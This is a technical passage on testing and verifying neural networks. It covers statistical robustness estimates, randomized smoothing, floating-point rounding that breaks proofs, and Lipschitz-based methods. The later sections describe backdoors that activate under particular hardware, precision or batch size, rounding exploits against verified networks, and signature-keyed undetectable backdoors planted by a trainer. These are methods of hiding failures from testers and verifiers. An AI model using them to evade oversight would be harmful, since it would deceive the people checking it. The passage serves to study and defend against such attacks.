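The Anderson–Darling test would not catch every departure from a bell curve. Suppose the scores around a picture follow a bell curve except in a small region, covering one change in 100,000, where the network is confidently wrong. A sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of missing this region. The remaining scores pass the test, and the fitted curve may give a failure rate of one in a billion, which is 10,000 times too low. Passing the test means only that the sample contains no strong evidence against normality, although Levy and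 Katz state that the test guarantees sound results. Confidence scores also lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot exactly follow a normal curve, which extends without limit in both directions.

The transformation is often needed. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Levy and Katz found that the scores were normally distributed before the transformation for only 1,282 of 10,000 test pictures.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, a verification algorithm that calculates the exact failure rate. Exact Count divides the input region into smaller and smaller pieces until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the volume of the unsafe ones. On problems that Exact Count finished, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact rates. On ACAS Xu problems that Exact Count could not finish within 24 hours, RoMA took less than 16 minutes.

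The comparison supports RoMA's estimates for common failures on small networks. It does not confirm the estimates for the unfinished problems, which have no exact rates to compare them with. An error of one percentage point is also far too large for a claim about one failure in a million. Plain counting achieves an accuracy of one percentage point with about 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, without any assumption about how the scores are distributed.

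Levy and Perl acknowledge that when random typing errors change a sentence, language models' scores often fail the normality test even after transformation. RoMA was still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact results in a check against every possible typing error. But the failure rates in this check were around 5% and 6%, so it did not test rare failures either.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to a whole category of inputs, such as all pictures of pedestrians. It runs RoMA on a random selection of inputs from the category and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error that comes from using a sample. With 100 pictures, we can be 95% confident that the true average is at most 12 percentage points worse than the estimate. Reducing this margin to one point takes about 15,000 pictures.

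This is why Levy and Perl's proposal is impractical for very low failure rates. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to certify a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. That would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ pictures, even if every one had a perfect score. At one run per picture, VGG-16 would need over 200 million years. The inequality also accounts only for error from the random choice of pictures, not for any error in RoMA's curve for each picture. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is very conservative and that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures. Their braking example illustrates the procedure but includes no measurements.

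### Certifying an averaged classifier

Sampling can also produce a guarantee against every small change, including one that an adversary chooses, but only for a modified classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of an input and add noise to each value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They run the original classifier on each copy, and the modified classifier returns the most common label.

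Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label. The smoothed classifier then keeps its answer under every change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all input values. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326 and R is about 1.16.

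The formula is easiest to understand when a straight boundary separates two labels. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the input must be 2.326 standard deviations from the boundary, which is 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Moving the input by less than that leaves more than half of the copies on the original side, so the most common label stays the same. A straight boundary is the worst case, because with any other shape and the same p, the input must move at least as far before the original label loses its majority.

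A tester doesn't know p exactly, so they have to use a lower confidence limit from sampling. If 3,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.55 for σ = 0.5. If three million copies all do, the radius is 2.38, so a thousand times as many runs increase it by only about half.

The radius can also seem larger than it is. If a change of size 1.16 affects all 150,528 values of a VGG-16 input equally, each value changes by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one grey level.

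Most importantly, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original. Suppose the original labels a picture and 99% of its noisy copies "dog", but labels another picture, at a distance of 0.1, "cat". The smoothed classifier labels both pictures "dog", because it takes a vote among many noisy copies of each. Its certificate of 1.16 is valid, even though the original has a counterexample at a distance of 0.1.

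Getting the guarantee therefore requires deploying the smoothed classifier, which needs several runs for each answer. PixelDP, an earlier method that also averages over noise, can take 3 to 42 times as long as an ordinary network, according to Baluta and colleagues. They also used PROVERO to sample beyond PixelDP's certified distance on 25 pictures. Even at five times that distance, they report with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of random changes altered the label. A network can therefore have a small certified distance and still rarely fail under much larger random changes.

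How well a smoothed classifier works depends on how often the original is right across the whole neighbourhood of an input. Baluta and colleagues compare two classifiers. The first has no failures very close to the input but is wrong in most of the wider neighbourhood, while the second has one close failure but is right almost everywhere else. The second is better to smooth, although an adversary could break it more easily before smoothing.

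### Sampled ranges in place of proved ones

Conformal prediction uses sampled outputs to find a range that will probably contain the next output. Suppose a tester runs the two-neuron network on 999 random inputs and sorts the outputs. If one more input comes from the same distribution, its output is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. The new output therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 950th smallest of the 999, which would be about 1.81, and at least a 99.9% chance of being no larger than the highest.

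These probabilities are averages over all the sets of 999 inputs the tester might have drawn. For 95% confidence about the particular set the tester drew, the 99.9% falls to 99.7%, which is also the figure given by 999 runs without a failure. For a network with several outputs, the tester first reduces each list of outputs to one number, such as its distance from a predicted centre, and then sorts those numbers.

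NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 verification contest, normally computes ranges that contain every possible output. Ladner and colleagues report that it also has a conformal method, which can handle larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV's successor, n2v, also offers conformal verification. The contest's scoring has no separate category for probabilistic results, so a tool that reports "holds" on this basis gives the same answer as one with a proof.

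Other researchers use samples inside an ordinary verifier. Bound propagation needs a range for each neuron, and these ranges become too wide in later layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) runs the network on random inputs and uses the lowest and highest values observed at each neuron as its range. The rest of the calculation is the same as in CROWN and related methods.

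Their paper illustrates the possible gain with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers. Interval bounds allow the input of one second-layer ReLU to range from −36 to 28, although its true maximum is 22. Sampling random inputs would give a maximum slightly below 22, so the upper line that bounds the ReLU would fit more closely. But this line is not a valid bound for the few network inputs that push the ReLU's input beyond the observed range, so the verifier's answer is no longer a proof.

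The basic sampling formula bounds how often a neuron exceeds its observed range, but not by how much. Marzari and colleagues therefore add results from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the largest possible values from the largest observed ones. With at least 99% confidence, they certify changes up to 3.62 times as large as those that worst-case verifiers can prove safe. They also report certifying changes up to 2.26 times as large as randomized smoothing does, though smoothing certifies a different classifier. Unlike the other sampling methods here, their method requires access to the network's activations and weights.

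### Random inputs and chosen ones

All these results depend on the input distribution. For the same network, P2 fails 2.56% of the time if both inputs are uniform, never if x₁ is always below 0.9, and 51% of the time if x₁ is always between 0.9 and 1.

Many experiments use uniform noise because it is easy to generate, but real disturbances follow other patterns. Levy and Katz mention scratches on a camera lens as a natural cause of failures. A scratch changes neighbouring pixels together, whereas uniform noise changes each pixel independently and almost never produces anything like a scratch. A low failure rate under uniform noise therefore gives little information about the failure rate with a scratched lens. To estimate that rate, the tester would have to generate realistic scratches and sample from those.

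The samples must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive images from one drive show much the same road and weather, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If engineers retrain a network on the failures they find and then run the same inputs again, a perfect result no longer supports the 0.1% limit, so they need new inputs. The model must not carry information from one run to the next, or an early test could influence a later one.

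An adversary can easily find failures that random sampling would almost never find, especially in a model with many inputs. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 150,528 input values, with weights of equal size, and each value may change by up to ε. Uniformly random changes mostly cancel out, while an adversary can make every change push the score in the same direction. The adversary's best change moves the score 672 times as far as the standard deviation of a random one. If 1% of that movement were enough to cause a failure, random sampling would find one about once in 100 billion runs, but an adversary could find one by computing a single gradient.

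Real networks are not linear, but the same effect helps explain why gradient attacks find failures that random noise misses. Webb and colleagues say that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when an effective adversary exists. Levy and Katz likewise restrict RoMA to accidental disturbances.

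## Properties that can be checked only on the running model

Most verifiers analyze a network as a function in exact arithmetic, while the program that runs the network rounds the numbers it computes. The results rarely differ by much, but a proof about the function doesn't automatically hold for the program. Testing avoids this problem because it runs the program itself. It can also check requirements that nobody knows how to write as constraints, such as steering correctly in fog.

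### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218 but not the whole number between them, so a computer rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216. The result of a sum then depends on the order of its terms:

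- 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 gives 2.
- 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because each 1 disappears in the rounding.

In exact arithmetic, both sums are 2. A neuron may add thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs in a batch.

Rounding can break a property even when the order of operations is fixed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, its value never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the denominator up.

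Engineers often quantize a network, reducing its precision further to save memory and time. In Bollig's altered network from the first section, the output provably exceeds both inputs when they lie between 0 and 9. If an engineer rounds every weight and bias to one decimal place, the inputs 0 and 9 give 8.38, which is less than 9, so the property fails. Practical quantization is usually finer than this, but a proof about the original weights still doesn't cover the rounded ones. The verifier has to analyse the quantized network instead.

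### Counterexamples to proved properties

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that break properties a verifier had declared proved. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier from Tjeng and colleagues, on two small image classifiers. Their search has three steps:

1. Darken a picture until the verifier only just declares the network robust around it.
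2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong label.
3. Run the real program on that input, add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep those that lower the score of the correct label relative to the others.

They tried this on 32 pictures from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced a counterexample:

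| How PyTorch computes convolutions | Handwritten digits (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. In 18 of the 82 cases, the input from the second step failed in the real program without any random changes.

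These numbers don't measure how often proofs fail on ordinary pictures, because Jia and Rinard chose pictures at the edge of robustness. CROWN, whose looser bounds acted as a safety margin, proved 29 of the 32 original digit pictures robust but none of the darkened ones.

An engineer might therefore prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that no fixed margin is safe if an attacker can choose the weights. They built a network with one neuron that CROWN proved could never activate, though only by the narrowest possible margin. Rounding errors activated it in all five implementations. Further layers could multiply this tiny error by ten million, causing a large change in the final scores.

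### Networks designed to fail on some machines

Szász and colleagues took this further by hiding a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, in this case a particular computing environment. To a classifier of handwritten digits, they added neurons that compute sums like the ones above, whose results depend on the precision or the order of addition. The result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels.

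One of these networks is 98.11% accurate in PyTorch on a GPU when it receives ten pictures at a time, but only 0.11% accurate when it receives one at a time on the same GPU. A tester who used batches to save time would not see that the network misclassifies almost every picture submitted on its own. Tests therefore need to use the same hardware, software, precision and batch size as the deployed system.

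Szász and colleagues then gave their networks to ten verifier configurations, including several versions of β-CROWN. All ten detected the backdoor just described. But every configuration missed a backdoor that responds to a precision different from the verifier's own, and another that depends on this sum in 64-bit arithmetic:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, with 512 ones

Adding the terms from left to right gives exactly 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, rounding removes every 1 and the sum is 0, which triggers the backdoor. A verifier that adds from left to right never rounds, so its interval contains only 512. A verifier can therefore miss a result that another order would produce, even if it allows for rounding in its own calculation.

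That network worked normally in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so ordinary accuracy tests there would also have missed the backdoor. Such attacks require someone to design the weights, so they are mainly a concern for networks from an untrusted source.

### Replaying counterexamples in the contest

The verification contest has to decide which program's output counts, because its networks come in ONNX, a common file format that does not fix the order of additions. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier contests accepted a counterexample if it met the required conditions to within a small tolerance, but this can change the property being checked. In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, the output y never exceeds 2, so the property y ≤ 2 is true. A counterexample needs y > 2, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 0), whose output is exactly 2, would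 count as one. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both would be right under the rules.

In 2026, the submitted input had to lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers ran the network on it in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ignored any output the tool had reported. An output that qualified only because of the tolerance could not overturn another tool's proof.

The organisers call the rule a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds. An input very close to the boundary may violate the property in ONNX Runtime but satisfy it in another program. Fixing the version makes the decision repeatable, but not valid for every implementation. A verifier whose answer is correct in exact arithmetic could lose points because of a counterexample that only exists due to rounding.

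Such cases seem to be rare among networks not designed to deceive a verifier. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties with reported counterexamples from contest benchmarks and translated them into C programs. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of them. This supports the reliability of reported counterexamples but doesn't directly test reported proofs.

### Proofs about the arithmetic that runs

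A verifier can account for rounding by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so that its interval contains both the exact result and the rounded one. Jia and Rinard note that some incomplete verifiers already do this for networks that compute weighted sums directly. Switching to the Winograd method or a lower-precision chip would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. Szász and colleagues agree that bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the program. Matching one order isn't enough when the order changes unpredictably between runs, as it often does in parallel computing.

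Quantization can remove the ambiguity. If all activations are multiples of 0.25 and all weights are multiples of 0.5, every weighted sum is a multiple of 0.125. As long as every implementation's error is smaller than 0.0625, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 0.125 gives the exact answer on every machine. Networks whose weights and activations are only +1 or −1 are an extreme case. Jia and Rinard consider verification of such networks both sound and complete, although it can still be hard in practice, as with the contest's traffic sign classifiers.

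Another approach is to verify the source code. A C program specifies the number types and the order of operations, and software verifiers can analyze both. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, an incorrect answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest.

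The table lists the two tools with the most correct answers. CBMC's wrong answers are in brackets, while ESBMC gave none.

| Programs | Tasks | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and activation functions | 115 | 45 (66) | 52 |
| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Small networks built for the study | 380 | 177 (48) | 38 |
| Networks from the verification contest | 331 | 80 | 0 |

The contest networks have between 64 and 512 neurons, which Manino and colleagues describe as the upper limit of what these tools can handle. The real limit may be lower, because CBMC reported a violation in 426 of its 492 answers, so some of its correct answers could be luck. Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle much larger networks, the size of VGG-16.

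Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC, a tool the researchers help develop, solved 231 of the tasks and made ten errors, while the 2026 version solved 114 and made none.

The study tested every possible input where it could. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the researchers checked 115 properties of mathematical and activation functions on all of them and found that 29 fail. Exhaustive testing works for functions of one number but not for a network with many inputs.

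### Fog, rain and rotation

Some requirements are hard to encode because nobody can define the set of inputs precisely. A change in brightness is easy to encode, since it adds the same number to every pixel. Rotation is harder but possible. Pei and colleagues built a verifier, Neurify, that supports small pixel changes, brightness, contrast and rotation, but not blurring, objects that block the view, or weather. They explain that weather is difficult to represent mathematically without strong assumptions.

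One such assumption would be that fog is a fixed picture, which a program blends into the scene with opacity t. Each pixel's value then changes linearly with t, so a verifier could check every opacity at once. But the proof would apply only to that picture of fog.

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used image-editing software to add rain and fog to pictures from a car's camera. They tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a contest for self-driving software. The networks output a steering angle between −1 and 1, where 1 means 25 degrees.

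Nobody had recorded the correct angle for the altered pictures, so the researchers relied on metamorphic testing. This method checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs, without requiring the right answer to each. A program that adds two numbers should, for example, return the same result for (a, b) as it does for (a, 0) and (b, 0) combined. In DeepTest, the relation is that fog should hardly change the steering. The test reports an error if

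(human angle − network's angle on the altered picture)² > λ · MSE

where the human angle belongs to the unaltered picture and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ. With λ = 5, a network called Rambo, whose MSE is 0.05, may be wrong by up to 0.5, or 12.5 degrees, before the test reports an error.

Tian and colleagues found 6,339 errors at this setting:

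| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 34 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 23 |
| Single changes, such as blur or rotation | 152 | 129 | 49 | 27 |
| Combined changes, chosen to raise neuron coverage | 89 | 65 | 666 | 46 |

Almost two thirds of the errors came from Rambo in fog, while Chauffeur had the most trouble with rain. An average over all conditions would have hidden this difference. Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy pictures. On the remaining pictures, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

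The counts depend heavily on λ. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduces the errors in rain from 741 to 63 and in fog from 4,448 to 2,801. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated weather may differ from real weather, so a failure on an edited picture is a reason to investigate, not proof that the car would fail on a foggy road.

### When the judge is wrong

The last column of the table counts cases in which the automatic rule reported an error but the researchers judged the steering safe. There were 130, or about 2% of the total. All four researchers reviewed the pictures and agreed on these cases, though they describe such judgments as subjective.

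A rule can also miss errors. A steering angle that is wrong by 12 degrees may take a car off the road, but Rambo's rule would accept it. Lowering λ would catch more of these errors but also raise more false alarms.

Large rotations cause another problem because they may change the correct steering angle. For single changes, Tian and colleagues therefore counted only settings at which a network's mean squared error stayed within 0.03 of its usual value. This removes many unfair tests, but it also discards any setting at which the network performs badly on average, and those failures may be the ones a tester most wants to find.

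People can judge requirements that have no formula, such as whether a manoeuvre looks safe, but they are slow. Another program can replace them if it is reliable enough. If that program is also a network, an engineer could in principle encode it together with the network being tested, but an ordinary program with no suitable encoding has to be run.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Relations between outputs were awkward to verify until recently, because version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format allowed only one network with one input and one output. Engineers had to merge two copies of a network into one file, which was then no longer the file they deployed. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a new version that allows several networks, or several uses of the same one. For the two-neuron network, this query asks whether raising the first input can ever lower the output:

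```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (and (<= X[0] U[0]) (== X[1] U[1]) (> Y[0] V[0])))
```

A solution would be a pair of inputs that breaks the relation. The new format also covers networks with several inputs and outputs, and properties of hidden layers. In each declaration, the user names a number type, such as the 32-bit format here, to specify which arithmetic the proof should cover. Every benchmark in the contest's regular track had a version in the new format, and the tools could read most of those versions.

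However, VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot define what a network file means because, as Roy and colleagues point out, ONNX has no formal definition of its operations. A working group has been preparing one for part of ONNX since 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore leaves a place for such a definition and specifies everything else. Also, a tool that reasons only in exact arithmetic still cannot handle rounding, even if the query specifies 32-bit numbers.

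### Testing the whole system

A deployed network is usually one part of a larger program. Rambo, for example, receives the differences between three consecutive pictures, and Chauffeur uses features from the previous 100. Suppose an engineer proves a property of a network that expects pixel values from 0 to 1, but the camera software supplies values from 0 to 255. The proof is still correct, but the system may fail on every picture, and a single test of the complete system could expose the mistake.

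Testing a running system does not require access to every part of it. Pei and colleagues report errors in commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. Encoding a whole system as a formula is much harder, because every part needs constraints.

DeepTest tested three networks that control only a car's steering. Its pictures came from recorded drives, so a wrong steering angle never changed the next picture. In a simulator, each decision does change the next picture, and small errors can add up until the car leaves its lane. However, mistakes in the simulated roads, sensors or physics can hide a real failure or create a false one.

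## What running the model cannot prove

To prove a property by running a model, a tester must either run the model on every input the property covers or know something about the model that runs alone cannot establish, such as a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. A dishonest trainer can also hide failures that no practical amount of testing would find.

### One untested input

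Suppose a tester sees only outputs, has run a model on part of an input set, and has found no failure. The argument that this proves nothing about the rest goes as follows:

1. At least one input in the set remains untested.
2. Some other model gives the same output as this one on every tested input, but breaks the property on the untested one.
3. The tester would have seen exactly the same outputs from that other model, and would have reached the same conclusion.
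4. If the conclusion was "the property holds", it is false for the other model, so the testing method is not sound.

Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help. Both models return the same outputs, so the tester would choose the same inputs for both. Choosing inputs at random supports only a claim about probability, as with the failure rates in the earlier section.

Step 2 may look doubtful, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous and can't change at just one point. But it can change in a very small region. The two-neuron network from earlier sections has inputs between −1 and 1 and computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose someone adds this term to y:

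1000 · ReLU(0.001 − |x₁ − 0.9| − |x₂|)

Adding the term takes five more ReLUs, since |z| is ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The term is zero almost everywhere, but at (0.9, 0) it raises the output from 1.8 to 2.8, so the altered network violates property P1 (y ≤ 2.5), which the original satisfies. A random input exposes the failure about once in 22 million runs, and the gradients don't reveal it outside the tiny region where the term is nonzero. A tester who can read the weights will notice the extra ReLUs, but must then reason about what they do.

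A tester who knows more about the model can sometimes reject step 2. For example, if the tester knew that the model was linear with two inputs, three well-chosen runs would determine it completely.

### Counting the runs

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, apply this reasoning to language models. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the property covers all sequences of up to n tokens, the number of sequences grows as Vⁿ. Any sound black-box verifier then needs a number of queries proportional to Vⁿ in the worst case. They state this lower bound without a proof, but it follows from the argument above. The worst case occurs when the property is true, because a tester can stop early only after finding a counterexample.

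With four tokens and sequences of one to three tokens, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 inputs, so 84 runs settle any property. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives very different numbers:

| Longest sequence | Number of sequences | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 198,000 years |
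| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9.9 billion years |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a proof needs a set of inputs that rules can describe, so that a verifier can reason about the rules. They propose approximating the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and numerical weights on its transitions. Their conversion covers a one-layer transformer and fills a table with the output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a maximum length of one already requires about 2.5 billion entries, so the conversion also soon has too many combinations to compute. A proof about the automaton would apply to the transformer only as far as the approximation is accurate.

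### A limit on how fast the output changes

The altered network could hide its failure because its output rises very steeply near (0.9, 0). A tester who knows that the output can't rise so steeply can draw conclusions about untested inputs. Suppose that for all inputs x and x′ in the set,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant of f. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the smallest valid L is the largest size the gradient reaches anywhere. If the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single value, the corresponding size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

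In the two-neuron network, the gradient is always (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (0, 0), so L = 2. Running the network at (0, 0) gives 0, and every input in the square lies within 1 of that point, so the output never exceeds 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Given L = 2, this one run proves y ≤ 2, and hence P1. The limit on L also excludes the altered network, for which L is 2,002.

Finding the smallest L takes some work. A quicker method multiplies one number per layer, its norm, which is the most that the layer can enlarge a change. Each layer's norm here is 2, because each weighted sum has two weights of size 1, and a ReLU never enlarges a change. The product is L = 4. The run at (0, 0) now proves only y ≤ 4, so the tester needs an even grid of inputs:

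- With three points per side, every input is within 1/3 of a grid point. The highest output on the grid is 4/3, so y ≤ 4/3 + 4/3, or about 2.67. This is too high.
- With four points per side, every input is within 1/4 of a grid point. The highest output on the grid is 1.5, so y ≤ 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. This proves P1 with 16 runs.

With k points per side, the limit is 2 + 2/k, which is always above 2. So no grid, however fine, can prove y ≤ 2 from L = 4, although a single run can prove it from L = 2.

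The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a small colour picture with 3,072 input values, a grid with four points per input would require 4³⁰⁷² runs, or about 10¹⁸⁴⁹.

### Where the limit comes from

Running the network can't establish L on its own. The outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ by 2, so L must be at least 2, but no finite number of runs can rule out a steeper slope somewhere else. The tester must either derive L from the weights or estimate it. Deriving it is a simple form of bound propagation, because it covers every input at once. An estimate may be too low, so a conclusion based on it isn't a proof.

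Lipschitz limits computed from the weights are often too loose to use. For the ten sum-and-difference layers in the section on bounding, the product of the norms is 32 times the smallest valid L, the same error as with intervals. Training can force L to stay small, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for transformers because it prevents the sharp changes in attention that some tasks need, and lowers accuracy in return for guarantees over very small distances. A Lipschitz limit also applies to distances between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, whereas a person who edits a text replaces whole tokens.

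### DeepGO

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use a Lipschitz constant, which they write as K, to decide where to run the network next. Their tool, DeepGO, finds the lowest and highest outputs to within a chosen tolerance. For one input value, it works like this when searching for the highest output:

1. Run the network at both ends of the range.
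2. From each result, draw a line that rises toward the other with slope K. The output can't lie above either line, so their crossing point is an upper limit.
3. Run the network at the input where the lines cross, which divides the range into two gaps.
4. Repeat in the gap with the highest crossing point, until that limit is close enough to the highest output seen.

On the line x₂ = 0 of the two-neuron network, with K = 4, the search starts as follows:

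| Runs so far | Newest input x₁ | Output there | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 4 | −0.3125 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 0.8125 | 1.625 | 2.19 |

Five runs show that P1 holds everywhere on this line. With several inputs, DeepGO nests the searches, so for each value of the first input that it tries, it searches over the second, and so on. If it tried five values of each input, eight inputs would take 5⁸ = 390,625 runs. The number of runs depends mainly on how many inputs may change, a restriction that Huang and colleagues also point out in their survey.

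This makes DeepGO fast when few inputs change. Ruan and colleagues trained six networks with two inputs and 100 to 1,000 neurons. DeepGO took at most 15.1 seconds on each, while Reluplex timed out on four of the six. The Reluplex times come from an earlier paper, whose experiments ran on a more powerful computer.

They also let eight pixels of a handwritten digit take any brightness, on networks with up to 19 layers. For one picture of a zero, the network's confidence in the right label could fall from 99.95% to 74.36%, with a tolerance of five percentage points, so no setting of those pixels could change the label. On another network, changing eight pixels of a nine could lower its confidence in the right label to 1.8%.

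The guarantee requires a valid K. Ruan and colleagues explain how to compute one from the weights, including for sigmoid and softmax layers. To save time, they also suggest estimating K by multiplying the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring runs by a number above 1. They argue that this K must eventually become large enough as the runs fill the range, but the program stops long before then. In the network with the hidden failure, the five inputs in the table give the same outputs as before, so a program using K = 4 would report y ≤ 2.19, although the output at (0.9, 0) is 2.8. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same rule for updating K, so its guarantee has the same weakness whenever the search stops early.

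### CLEVER

For local robustness, one run at the original picture is enough if L is small. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that a classifier keeps its label c under any change smaller than

min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)) / L_j

Here x₀ is the picture, f_c and f_j are the scores of labels c and j, and L_j is a Lipschitz constant of f_c − f_j near x₀. If the top two scores differ by 10 and L_j is 50 for the second label, that label gives a value of 10/50 = 0.2. If no other label gives a lower value, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the predicted label.

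An attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure. If it finds a failure at a distance of 0.5, the nearest one is at most 0.5 away, while the formula shows that it is at least 0.2 away.

Since L_j is hard to compute for a large network, Weng and colleagues estimate it. Their method, CLEVER, computes gradients at random points near the picture and records the largest. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a definite upper end, and uses that end as its estimate of the largest gradient. They applied CLEVER to ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet and Inception-v3, and its scores agreed well with the distances at which strong attacks succeeded.

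CLEVER estimates a distance within which no change to the input can alter the network's label. Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He masks the gradients of a fragile network by rounding its inputs, and CLEVER's estimate then implies that nothing can change the label. CLEVER requires a Lipschitz constant, which this network lacks because rounding makes its output jump, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. The constant then exists, but random points still almost always miss the ramps. He adds that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can have a similar effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when it does.

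*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and that some of its many random points will probably fall outside a small region of misleading points. It treats rounded inputs as a separate problem. This is a reasonable defence of CLEVER as a measurement, but it doesn't restore the proof, because a steep region can also be so small that the samples miss it. In the altered two-neuron network, the steep region covers one input in two million, so an estimate from 1,000 random gradients would almost certainly be L = 2 instead of 2,002.

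### Failures that a trainer hides

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone can build such hidden failures into a network deliberately. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly.

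One construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with a public key. The company adds a check that treats one part of the network's input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the network's answer. Otherwise the network behaves as before.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two versions differ. No efficient algorithm can do this if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist, as cryptographers generally assume. Even seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help the tester produce a new one. Every application has an altered version close to it that triggers the failure, whereas in the two-neuron example the failure was confined to one remote corner of the input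 space.

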